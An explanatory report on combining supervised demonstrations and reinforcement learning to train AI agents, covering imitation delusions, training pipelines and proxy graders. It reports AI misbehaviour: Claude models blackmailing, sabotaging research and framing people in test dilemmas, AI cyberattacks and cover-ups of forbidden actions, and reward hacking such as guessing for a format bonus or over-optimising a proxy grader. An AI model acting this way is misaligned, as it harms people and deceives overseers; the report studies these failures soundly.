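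The team can't try every alternative. It can let its agent open the wrong file and see that this wasted a step, but it has the budget for only one experiment, so someone has to compare the final proposals without seeing both outcomes.

### Knowledge from outside the record

Suppose the demonstrators talk to colleagues before starting work. On half of the projects they hear that the new wording confuses readers, and on the other half that the new training data contains errors. Neither problem appears in the files the agent will see. When demonstrators have heard about the wording, they propose testing the old model 90% of the time. When they have heard about the data, they propose that test 20% of the time and retraining on half of the new data the other 80%.

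An agent that imitates them perfectly will propose the test 55% of the time, the average of 90% and 20%. The trouble starts with what it writes next, because its own proposal is now part of the text from which it continues. Let W mean that the wording is the problem, and a that the proposal is to test the old model. Among the demonstrations with this proposal,

P(W | a) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.55 = 0.82

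So the agent has learned that this proposal usually comes from someone with good reason to suspect the wording, and it will tend to continue in the same way. But the agent had heard nothing. It drew the proposal from its learned probabilities, and the draw provides no information about the project. The correct probability is

P(W | do(a)) = P(W) = 0.5

Here do(a) means that the agent chose the action itself, without the knowledge that guided the demonstrators.

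In the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error a delusion, in which the agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the world. Their simplest case has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An imitator without this knowledge picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it holds the prize, although the real chance is one half.

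Further actions can make the delusion worse. In the research example, the agent started with even odds that the wording was to blame, and its proposal raised them to 4.5 to 1. If its next step is also 4.5 times as common among demonstrators who had heard about the wording as among those who hadn't, the odds rise to about 20 to 1, or 95%, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the project.

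Contrary evidence doesn't always correct an imitator that treats its own actions as an expert's, as another example from Ortega and colleagues shows. One of five levers pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows the best lever and pulls it in 60% of rounds, and each of the others in 10%. When the imitator pulls a lever and loses, the loss should cut the odds that this lever is the best, compared with any one of the others, to a third of their previous value. But the imitator also treats the pull as an expert's, which multiplies the odds by six, so they double after a loss. In one run the imitator pulled the same wrong lever in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When Ortega and colleagues stopped counting the imitator's pulls as evidence, it came to favour the best lever in all three runs they show.

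Informative observations help, but more demonstrations of the same kind don't, even with a perfect model, because everyone who made them had the hidden knowledge. Suppose the experiment's result is twenty times as likely if the data is to blame as if the wording is. The correct probability that the wording is to blame then drops from 50% to 5%, and the deluded agent's drops from 82% to 18%, so the agent now suspects the data. If the result is inconclusive, the agent stays at 82%. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. That may be true of much software work, but a research team's files often leave out what people said in meetings.

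One remedy is to have an expert with the hidden knowledge say what they would do at each point in the agent's own runs. The agent then sees its own actions followed by different advice on different projects, and learns that those actions are not evidence about the hidden knowledge. DAgger collects corrections in the same way, but to fix errors from imperfect copying, so its advantage over SFT shrinks as the agent copies the expert more exactly. When the expert has knowledge the agent lacks, even an exact copy is wrong, so the corrections remain necessary.

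The team could also give the demonstrators only the files that the agent will have. The demonstrators would then take steps that a well-informed expert would skip. For example, an expert who has already heard about the confusing wording won't ask a colleague about it, so their trajectories can't teach an agent to ask.

Hindsight causes the same problem. Researchers who write up their reasoning after a project has ended may present as obvious something that only the result showed. The explanations in *Early Experience* carry a similar risk, because the model writes them after seeing both outcomes but must later produce them before it acts. Such explanations do no harm in an online shop where the page already shows the price, but an agent trained on explanations of finished experiments could learn to describe results it doesn't have.

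### Copying the manner of an expert

A record of good work shows how an expert writes as well as what they decide. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT's own answers, but tests of specific abilities showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy.

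That result is now partly out of date as a general judgement of imitation. The software agents described earlier learned from demonstrations to resolve about half of a set of real issues, as measured by tests that a confident tone cannot affect. Ren and colleagues found that the same reasoning data taught a strong model useful habits but taught a weak one mostly the appearance of them. The concern remains for work that has no such tests. In the VARL experiments, for instance, SFT taught a model to make small, human-looking edits but did little to make them correct.

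Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that learning a teacher's style can also damage what a model already knows. They study a simple classifier that can express two meanings, each with several phrasings. It scores each phrasing by adding a part for its meaning to a part for its style, and outputs the phrasing with the highest total. Suppose the right answer is "the wording changed" and the style parts all start at zero. Suppose also that the teacher always uses the same phrase when the data is at fault, but varies its phrasing when the wording is at fault.

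| Phrasing | Meaning | Style after SFT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, first phrasing | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wording, second phrasing | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Data, favourite phrase | 0.6 | +0.7 | 1.3 |
| Data, other phrase | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

The classifier still gives the right meaning a higher score, 1.0 against 0.6. But the favourite phrase now has the highest total, so the answer is wrong.

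Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen even if every demonstration is correct and the classifier has fully mastered the earlier task. SFT and RL push the meaning scores in the same direction. A model that starts RL without a preference among phrasings doesn't develop one, because all correct phrasings earn the same reward. With SFT, the model does develop a preference if the teacher favours some phrasings.

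The proof is about a much simpler system than a language model. The system's answers are single tokens, training doesn't change how it represents the question, and the proof guarantees errors only for a limited stretch of training. In the proof, RL also receives a perfectly accurate reward, which a judgement task lacks. A grader that scored proposals higher for being polished would bring the style preference back.

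The proof does suggest an easy precaution. This kind of drift disappears when the teacher uses the different phrasings equally often, so a team could collect demonstrations from several researchers or rewrite each one in several styles. The rewriting should preserve the reasoning. In the running example, the whole decision depends on the observation that "two things changed at once", which a rewriter could mistake for a cautious habit of speech.

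### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has tested whether demonstrations work better when they include the reasons for the agent's actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where an agent with a strong goal can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

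They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. For a second version, they gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions, such as being open about its uncertainty and respecting rules, and removed them before training. The responses still showed good behaviour, but also discussed the ethics of the situation. A third dataset replaced these dilemmas with conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and asks Claude for advice.

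| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action, in situations very like the test, improved the model's behaviour surprisingly little. A dataset in which the model advises a person matched the best of the other datasets with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though the test required the model to act for itself. Training on this advice also gave the best results on a broader automated audit. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar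 situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The reasons may explain only part of the improvement. Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) in view. Misbehaviour was 19% without the rewriting, so advice alone was not enough. But rewriting can improve the recommendation as well as the explanation, and the advice data also covered different situations. A cleaner test would keep the recommendations fixed and change only the reasons.

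*Model Spec Midtraining* comes closer to such a test. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could still learn different values from the same examples, depending on which specification they had read about. In the running example, a demonstration of testing the old model likewise fits both the principle "first separate changes that happened together" and the principle "distrust reworded questions". Documents that explain the first principle could make the agent more likely to learn it.

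Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful view in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also lists recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

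The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalised much further than others, but they don't claim that their methods are enough. Anthropic has used those methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's assessment is evidence that teaching reasons has not solved the problem of generalisation. Teaching reasons is still more likely to help than training on more cases like the test.

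Research decisions are also harder to explain than the wrongness of blackmail. Anthropic's staff could say what Claude should do about blackmail and had already written down why. *TASTE* found that experienced researchers disagree about how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty, so their explanations may teach an agent conflicting priorities. Stronger teacher models may also leave more of their reasons unwritten. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, which could make its trajectories poor training examples.

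A team could still borrow the idea behind the advice data by training its agent to advise other researchers on which experiment to run, with careful explanations. It could then use twin cases to check whether the agent's own choices had improved. Nobody appears to have tried this on research decisions.

### When better records are enough

A team making new demonstrations can include much of what demonstrations usually leave out. It can limit the demonstrators to the files the agent has, collect demonstrations of the same decision in several styles, and ask the demonstrators for their reasons and the options they rejected. This takes more of the experts' time per trajectory, but Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that a small set with good explanations can be more useful than a large one without them.

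Old records are harder to repair. If nobody remembers what the researchers heard in meetings, adding more such records reinforces the same delusion. An expert then has to give feedback on what the agent does, at least on the decisions where outside knowledge mattered. The expert can correct the agent or compare two proposals rather than assign a score.

Feedback is also the only way to cover options that no expert would consider. Experts can list the alternatives they rejected, but they can't anticipate every mistake a particular model will make, and those mistakes change as it trains. Liu and colleagues collected their alternatives once, from the untrained model, and assumed the expert's action was better without having an expert compare them. That assumption is unsafe for research decisions, because the agent's proposal may sometimes be better, and an expert has to read both to find out.

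## Combining demonstrations and rewards where results can be checked

When a program can check the result of a task, no expert has to compare two attempts. Developers can then use demonstrations and rewards together. They usually start with SFT, which gets the model to succeed at least some of the time, and then use RL to make success more frequent. Many add another round of SFT on the RL-trained model's best attempts.

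### Why RL needs a head start

GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with different scores. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

| Success rate of one attempt | Groups with at least one success | Groups with successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 83% | 83% |
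| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 34% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model learns nothing from more than 99% of its groups, while at 20% it learns from most of them. The last row shows why developers also remove tasks that the model has nearly mastered.

*EmbodyAgent* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on simulated robot tasks. The model initially failed all 100 test cases because every episode ended with output in an invalid format. After SFT on 1,475 examples from a teacher model, it succeeded in 14 cases, and RL then raised this to 84. At the start of RL, 8.4% of its training attempts succeeded. At that rate, if all the tasks were equally hard, about half of all groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success.

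RL contributed 70 of the 84 points here, but without the first 14 it would have had nothing to reinforce. In Sagtani and Garg's experiment, by contrast, many groups had identical scores after SFT, and RL added almost nothing.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to the pipelines of 2026

The current recipe goes back to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek had first tried RL without any demonstrations. This worked because the base model could already solve some of the problems, but the resulting model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek started with SFT on thousands of long worked examples and then ran RL. It used the RL-trained model's best attempts in a much larger round of SFT, and finished with more RL.

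Training recipes reported in 2026 still put SFT before RL but divide the work between the two stages differently. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe based on public data. Other reports include *Motif 3* (2026), from Motif Technologies, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| | Motif 3 (August) | Rufus-Air (September) | Beam (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
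| SFT | Public and synthetic data, including corrected mistakes | 9 million examples from 17 public datasets | A short stage |
| RL | Six specialists, trained separately | Seven stages, one after another | Two specialists, trained separately |
| Merging | Seven teachers into one model | Not needed | Two teachers into one model |

Chang and colleagues call SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". Beam's developers use SFT mainly to teach formats and tool-call syntax, and rely on RL for most of the improvement. The two teams started from different base models, so their results can't show which approach is better.

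Motif Technologies used a model's mistakes to decide which demonstrations to make. The company trained a preliminary model and looked through the model's failed trajectories for decisions that tended to go wrong. It then generated similar situations and collected corrected actions for them. It set the preliminary model aside and trained a new one on the full data. This is like a single round of DAgger, because the corrections cover situations that a model's own actions led to.

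Six of Motif 3's seven specialists were trained with RL, but the software engineering specialist had only further SFT. It was trained on model-written attempts that passed the tests, excluding any in which the model had looked up the known fix. The finished model resolved 76.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The developers' account of this training gives benchmark scores only for the finished model, so it is unclear how much each specialist contributed.

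Another round of SFT can undo some of what a model learned through RL. *Limite 1B* (2026) alternated RL with short rounds of SFT when training a small model, because long RL runs became unstable. It then averaged the model's weights from before and after SFT to combine the new abilities with the behaviour learned through RL.

### Gains stage by stage

Chang and colleagues measured what each RL stage added beyond the previous one. The table leaves out their last stage, which used a learned model of human preferences to score the attempts.

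| RL stage | How it grades attempts | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Known answers | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Programming | Tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Following instructions | Programs and a language model | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General tool use | Final state of a database | Tau2-Retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Software and command line | Tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
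| Web research | A language model with the known answer | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |

After the programming stage, the model solved 75.9% of problems on the first attempt, up 7.3 points. With eight attempts per problem, the gain was only 2.3 points, from 85.1% to 87.4%. RL had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The software stage added little, and the finished model was back at 65.6%. The stage was short, with about 4,000 tasks, because every attempt required a separate test environment and up to hundreds of tool calls. The model was also strong before this stage, after SFT on about 549,000 software trajectories and four earlier stages of RL.

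The stages run roughly from rewards that are hard to cheat to rewards that are easy to cheat, which limits how long the model trains on the second kind. One such reward, in the web research stage, was a small bonus for answering in the required format, which the model learned to collect by guessing without searching. The researchers removed the bonus and gave a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. The model could still make two pointless searches and then answer from memory, so they also inspected its trajectories.

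They also changed GRPO for this stage by no longer dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in a group. That division hides how large the differences between scores are. In a group of 16 where the other 15 answers score 0, an answer gets an advantage of +3.75 whether it is correct and scores 1 or gets partial credit of 0.1. When a language model awards the credit, that 0.1 may be an error. Scores on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 during training without the division, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

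Most of the web research questions were unsuitable for RL. Chang and colleagues started with 36,614 and removed about a quarter because the model could answer them without tools. The model then attempted each remaining question eight times with tools, solving 31.4% of them every time and 15.5% not at all. They kept only the questions it had solved one to three times, about 2,200.

### How much SFT to do first

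Too much SFT could leave RL without a training signal, even if the model scores well. For example, two models could both score 50% on a benchmark. The first has a 50% chance of solving each task, while the second always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. About 99% of the first model's groups of eight attempts at a task would contain both successes and failures, but none of the second model's would.

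In their October survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this as a trade-off. Strong imitation gives the best results from SFT alone, but it can remove the variety that RL needs. Some methods they survey therefore adapt SFT to the RL that will follow. One gives correct tokens more weight but preserves the relative probabilities of the alternatives, so the model keeps trying them.

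Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested when to switch. They express the best score a model could reach as

ceiling = score after SFT + largest possible gain from RL

To estimate the ceiling, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores during RL and extended it to unlimited computing power. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 worked solutions and averaged its scores over six mathematics benchmarks. RL without SFT quickly reached about 71.5 and levelled off, with an estimated ceiling of 74.3. SFT alone was slower but reached 76.9, and RL after SFT improved the model further.

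The best time to switch from SFT to RL was when the loss on held-out demonstrations had stopped falling or just begun to rise. More demonstrations raised the highest performance the model could reach, and harder problems raised it further. Ding and colleagues conclude that a very small, carefully chosen dataset is a poor basis for RL, even if it gives good results for its size after SFT.

The comparison favours SFT in one respect, because the RL runs used only about 37,000 problems. However, RL had not done better with the full set in preliminary tests. The results also come from mathematics, where a strong teacher can supply almost unlimited correct solutions. A model trained on a few hundred expert trajectories would start to overfit much sooner.

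Chang and colleagues stopped SFT at a similar point. Over three passes through their data, the training loss kept falling, from 0.84 to 0.34, but test scores levelled off during the first pass. They started RL from a version of the model saved during the second pass.

### A faulty baseline for mixed methods

Mixed methods use SFT and RL together rather than finishing SFT before RL begins. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes two main kinds. The first combines the SFT and RL losses in every update, with weights that change during training. CHORD, for example, moves gradually from SFT to RL on a fixed schedule. The second chooses a method for each task, such as SFT for tasks the model can't solve and RL for the rest.

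Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that two software bugs had weakened the SFT models used in many of the comparisons where several mixed methods appeared to beat SFT followed by RL.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too large for a processor's memory, the software splits it into smaller parts and adds up the updates from each. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed passed on only the update from the first part, so the model learned nothing from the other examples. No error message appeared. The bug had been in the code since September 2024.

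The other bug was that some programs averaged the loss within each part of the batch and then across the parts. If one part had 100 tokens and another had 900, each token in the shorter part counted nine times as much as one in the longer part.

Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0. A separate program without these bugs gave an average of 53.8. The next table compares the corrected results with the published scores of four mixed methods, all using Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

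| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |

SFT followed by RL scored highest in mathematics, but SRFT scored higher in other subjects. The bugs don't explain every earlier result. SRFT's developers had compared it with an SFT model trained at a tenth of the usual learning rate, and Limozin and colleagues gained 5.5 points by changing settings like this one.

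RL was still important after SFT. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the SFT model scored 24.6%, about chance, and RL raised this to 40.6%. Much of the benefit came early, with 50 steps of RL at a higher learning rate bringing the mathematics average to 55.6. The whole process used about half as much computation as LUFFY.

The gap was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with less mathematics in its pretraining. SFT followed by RL scored 43.7, and the best mixed method scored 21.5. About 60% of the SFT-trained model's attempts succeeded at the start of RL. The two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues ran themselves started with a success rate near zero and never exceeded 30%. Some of the other published scores came from runs with a different prompt format, but the cold-start problem probably explains much of the difference.

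Limozin and colleagues point out that a mixed method might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model. Ding and colleagues tried this with several mixed methods, and ordinary RL did better. Both teams studied mathematics, where each attempt is a single long answer. Agents work over many turns, so researchers have developed other ways to combine demonstrations and rewards.

### RL from selected points in demonstrations

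RL on whole trajectories is slow because the agent has to work through each task many times. *PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, uses demonstrations to avoid most of this work. The method, also called PivotRL, has three steps:

1. Cut each demonstration into turns, so that every turn gives a history and the expert's next action.
2. At each turn, sample several actions from the starting model and check which are acceptable. Keep the turns with mixed results and a low success rate, called pivots.
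3. Run GRPO on single actions at these pivots.

Choosing the turns matters because 71% of randomly chosen ones gave no signal. The model's actions there were either all acceptable or all unacceptable.

The check also has to accept alternatives to the expert's action. In the running example, the agent searches for an old result on the reworded questions, and many queries would find it. PivotRL might compare the structure of two tool calls, apply a task-specific rule, or ask a small language model whether the calls are equivalent. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, at turns chosen at random, the model scored 57.3% on a test of conversational tool use, slightly below SFT's 58.4%. The complete method scored 63.8%.

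This reduces a problem with SFT, which rewards only what the demonstrator did. Suppose the starting model gives acceptable actions a total probability of ρ. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal result of PivotRL's training is a total of

ρe^(1/β) / (1 − ρ + ρe^(1/β))

If ρ is 20% and β is 0.5, the total rises to 65%. Two acceptable actions that started at 15% and 5% end at about 49% and 16%, so the first is still three times as likely as the second. SFT on a demonstration of the second would make the first less likely, even though the two are equally good.

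The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model separately for four kinds of work. SFT and PivotRL used the same demonstrations.

| Type of work | Before | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tool use | 44.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 |
| Software issues | 19.1 | 37.4 | 32.7 |
| Command line | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| Web research | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

PivotRL did better than SFT on three of the four tasks, all except software issues. On eight tests of other abilities, scores fell by an average of 9.8 points after SFT but rose by 0.2 after PivotRL. The worst case was SFT on command-line tasks, which cut the model's score on a mathematics competition from 86.0% to 21.6%. Adding mathematics to the SFT data, as many developers do, might have prevented some of this loss.

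On software issues, PivotRL matched the accuracy of RL on whole trajectories while using about a quarter of the turns. But it always starts from an expert's history, so the agent gets no practice recovering from its own earlier mistakes. This may be one reason it did worse than SFT on software tasks, which can take many turns, although SFT has the same weakness.

NVIDIA also used PivotRL to train Nemotron-3-Super, a much larger model. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 12.9% to 61.3% during a stage that combined it with other RL. Rufus-Air started its software stage at 65.6% and gained only 2.2 points. The gain credited to RL therefore depends heavily on how well the model already does the task when RL begins.

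### Expert traces as privileged context

Another way to use a demonstration in RL is to show it to the agent as a hint, but the agent then practises with help it won't have in real use. Du and colleagues designed PACT to avoid this. The agent makes its attempts without a hint, and a grader scores them in the usual way. The training code adds the expert's trajectory to the context only after that.

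In many forms of RL, each token's advantage is multiplied by a ratio, its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. PACT calculates both probabilities as though the model had read the expert's trajectory:

ratio = πθ(token | task, expert trajectory, attempt so far) / π_old(token | the same)

The reward still determines whether a token should become more or less likely. The expert's trajectory affects how the weights change to achieve this. The agent uses the same weights when it acts without the trajectory, so Du and colleagues expect the improvement to carry over. To make this more likely, they use ordinary RL, without the trajectory, on 40% of the tasks.

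PACT also includes an SFT loss that at first trains the model to imitate the expert's tool calls and much of the expert's reasoning. Later in training, the loss gives less weight to the tool calls and covers a shorter part of the reasoning, which leaves the model freer to find its own solution.

The table gives the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on three tool-use benchmarks. MatchTIR is a form of RL that assigns credit to each step separately.

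| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 25.9 |
| SFT | 22.7 |
| GRPO | 26.9 |
| MatchTIR | 32.7 |
| SFT, then MatchTIR | 32.6 |
| PACT | 35.8 |

SFT before RL didn't help here. The starting model could already use tools well enough to solve some tasks, so it had less need for SFT first. SFT also made the model worse. Given the findings of Limozin and colleagues, this weak baseline is a reason for some caution about PACT's lead, which better SFT settings might have narrowed.

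Tests on one of the benchmarks show that the parts of PACT depend on one another. Ordinary RL alone scored 31.6. Adding only the SFT loss lowered the score to 30.2, and adding only the expert's trajectory raised it to 31.9. Adding both, without PACT's 40% of ordinary RL tasks, raised it to 33.2. When Du and colleagues removed the tool outputs from the trajectory, that score fell to 25.9, lower than with no trajectory.

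### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a teacher's rating of each token in the student's own attempt. In the form that *GLM-5* (2026) gives, the advantage of a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

| Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | +1.10 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 1% | 50% | −3.91 |

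This advantage, averaged over the student's own choices, is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the two agree. Ideal training therefore turns the student into a copy of the teacher, as ideal SFT on the teacher's work would. Unlike in SFT, however, the student learns in situations it has reached by itself, which addresses compounding error.

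The method also avoids the cold-start problem, because even a failed attempt gets a score for every token. It doesn't need a group of attempts to compare, and Motif 3's developers used just one per task at this stage. But the student can't learn to do better than the teacher, because a successful action scores poorly if the teacher assigns it a low probability.

Evidence on how much the method helps is mixed. In the earlier comparison with DAgger, its lead over SFT was small. Du and colleagues tested a version in which the teacher also reads an expert's trajectory. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this version averaged 29.2, compared with 22.7 for SFT and 35.8 for PACT.

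Its main use in the 2026 reports is to combine several specialists in one model. Motif 3 has seven specialist teachers, and each scores the student's attempts in its own field. The model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has twelve teachers. This lets developers train each specialist with the rewards and settings that suit its field, without one kind of training interfering with another.

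On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model has lost. GLM-5 was trained in several stages of RL, and later stages could weaken what it had learned in earlier ones. Its developers therefore added a final round of distillation, with versions saved after earlier stages as the teachers. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) tries to prevent such losses by training one copy of a model as an agent and then using it to teach a fresh copy. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), distillation comes between SFT and RL, so RL could still improve the student beyond its teacher.

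Distillation doesn't need a grader while it runs, and Motif 3's developers turned theirs off for this stage. But they had already used graders to train the seven teacher models. Six learned from scored attempts, and the seventh learned from attempts that passed tests.

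## Combining demonstrations and rewards where experts must judge

If no program can check a piece of work, a team can still ask an expert to judge it, but an expert can't read the tens of thousands of attempts that RL needs. The usual compromise is a proxy reward model, which scores attempts in the expert's place. Demonstrations can also help if they show how the expert evaluates work.

### An expert with time for a few thousand attempts

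Ye and Benton tested how far a limited amount of expert marking can go. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, the planning task mentioned earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to propose the best first experiment for an alignment research project. The project proposals, about 360 in all, came from two training programmes for safety researchers. Each plan had to fit into about a week of work and aim to yield as much information as possible for the time spent. Nobody ran the planned experiments.

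Stronger Claude models acted as the expert. They wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan, then scored it out of 100. For plans, a score of 50 meant work on par with that of a median alignment researcher.

Training directly on the expert's marks raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton measure cheaper methods by the share of this gain each one achieves. The gain isn't a true maximum, because further training made the models' outputs too uniform and the researchers had to choose a stopping point by hand.

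The simplest proxy is the untrained model, given the expert's marking instructions. Training on its marks helped at first, but within a few hundred steps the expert's marks began to fall while the proxy's were still rising, which is called over-optimisation. Ye and Benton had the expert mark samples every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the expert's marks fell. That version had recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 and 7 points.

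### How a useful grader becomes a harmful one

Over-optimisation can happen even when the proxy and the expert broadly agree. Suppose they mark four proposals from the running example out of ten, and the proxy overrates ambitious work:

| Proposed experiment | Expert's mark | Proxy's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Test the old model on the reworded questions | 9 | 7 |
| Repeat run 14 with a second random seed | 6 | 6 |
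| Retrain on half of the new data | 5 | 8 |
| Try five different learning rates | 4 | 3 |

The correlation between the two sets of marks is 0.5. If the agent starts by making each proposal equally often, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the results of training on the proxy's marks. A smaller β lets the agent move further from its starting policy.

| | Old model | Second seed | Half the data | Learning rates | Proxy's average | Expert's average |
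|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| β = 2.5 | 30% | 20% | 44% | 6% | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| β = 0.5 | 12% | 2% | 87% | under 1% | 7.9 | 5.5 |

At first, the agent mainly learns to avoid the worst proposal, which both graders mark down, so the expert's average rises. After that, it mainly shifts from better proposals to the one the proxy overrates. By the second row, the two graders' marks are no longer correlated across the proposals the agent now makes, and with more training the correlation becomes negative.

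Ye and Benton derive a general version of this. For a small update, the change in the expert's average mark is roughly

ΔJ ≈ η · E[R · A]

Here η is the size of the update, R is the expert's mark and A is the advantage calculated from the proxy's marks. The average is over the current model's attempts, so a high correlation before training doesn't guarantee a high one later. In their experiments the correlation fell during training. The formula also tended to overestimate improvement, and often predicted a gain when the expert's marks were already falling. The researchers suggest that faults such as incoherence or excessive length can set in very suddenly.

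Some errors in a proxy grader are harmless. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so adding five points to every score has no effect on training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a fixed bias also can't make the proxy's scores rise while a better grader's fall, so a growing gap between the two is a reliable sign of a harmful error.

### Fine-tuning the grader on expert assessments

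Ye and Benton's main method is a loop that updates the proxy as the agent changes:

1. Train the agent with RL on the proxy's marks.
2. Stop before over-optimisation does much damage, because it is hard to reverse.
3. Collect the expert's critiques of the agent's latest work.
4. Use the critiques to improve the proxy, then continue the RL.

The researchers tried two ways of improving the proxy. The first changed only its instructions. A strong model read ten attempts with the expert's critiques and wrote a marking guide. They generated 10 or 20 guides this way and kept the three that agreed best with the expert on several hundred other attempts. Most of the expert's work therefore went into choosing between guides and checking for over-optimisation.

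The second way was to train the grader with SFT, using the expert's written assessments as demonstrations. The agent learned only through RL.

| Proxy | Stories: gain recovered | Plans: gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| The same model with improved marking guides | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
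| Model fine-tuned on the expert's assessments | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Revised instructions helped with stories, although nearly all the improvement came in the first round. With plans, they did no better than the original instructions. It also made no difference whether the expert critiqued random attempts or those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most.

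Fine-tuning the grader worked much better. At ten minutes per plan, a tenfold saving would reduce the expert's work on plans from more than eight years to about ten months. Several experts could share that work, though a person would probably need more than ten minutes to write a detailed critique. The team also can't start with only a few examples, because in the story task, fine-tuning on a small number of assessments made the proxy agree less with the expert, and the smallest successful run began with 3,000.

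The written critiques were essential. A proxy trained to predict only the expert's marks was over-optimised within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. A proxy trained on critiques without marks did as well as one trained on both. An expert could therefore explain a plan's strengths and weaknesses without having to choose an exact mark.

Collecting new critiques during training also helped. Ye and Benton reran the story training from the start with the proxies saved after each round. The first proxy, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, could not recover the full gain, but the second and third could. DAgger corrects an agent in the situations its own actions lead to, and a grader seems to need the same kind of correction as the agent's work changes.

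Results may be weaker with human experts. When Opus 4.1 marked the same story repeatedly, its marks varied by only 4 to 5 points, while the researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed about which of two proposals was better. Haiku and Opus also come from the same company, so Opus's judgement may be unusually easy for Haiku to learn. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Even a perfect copy of the expert would still mark how good a plan looks and repeat any flaws in the expert's assessment.

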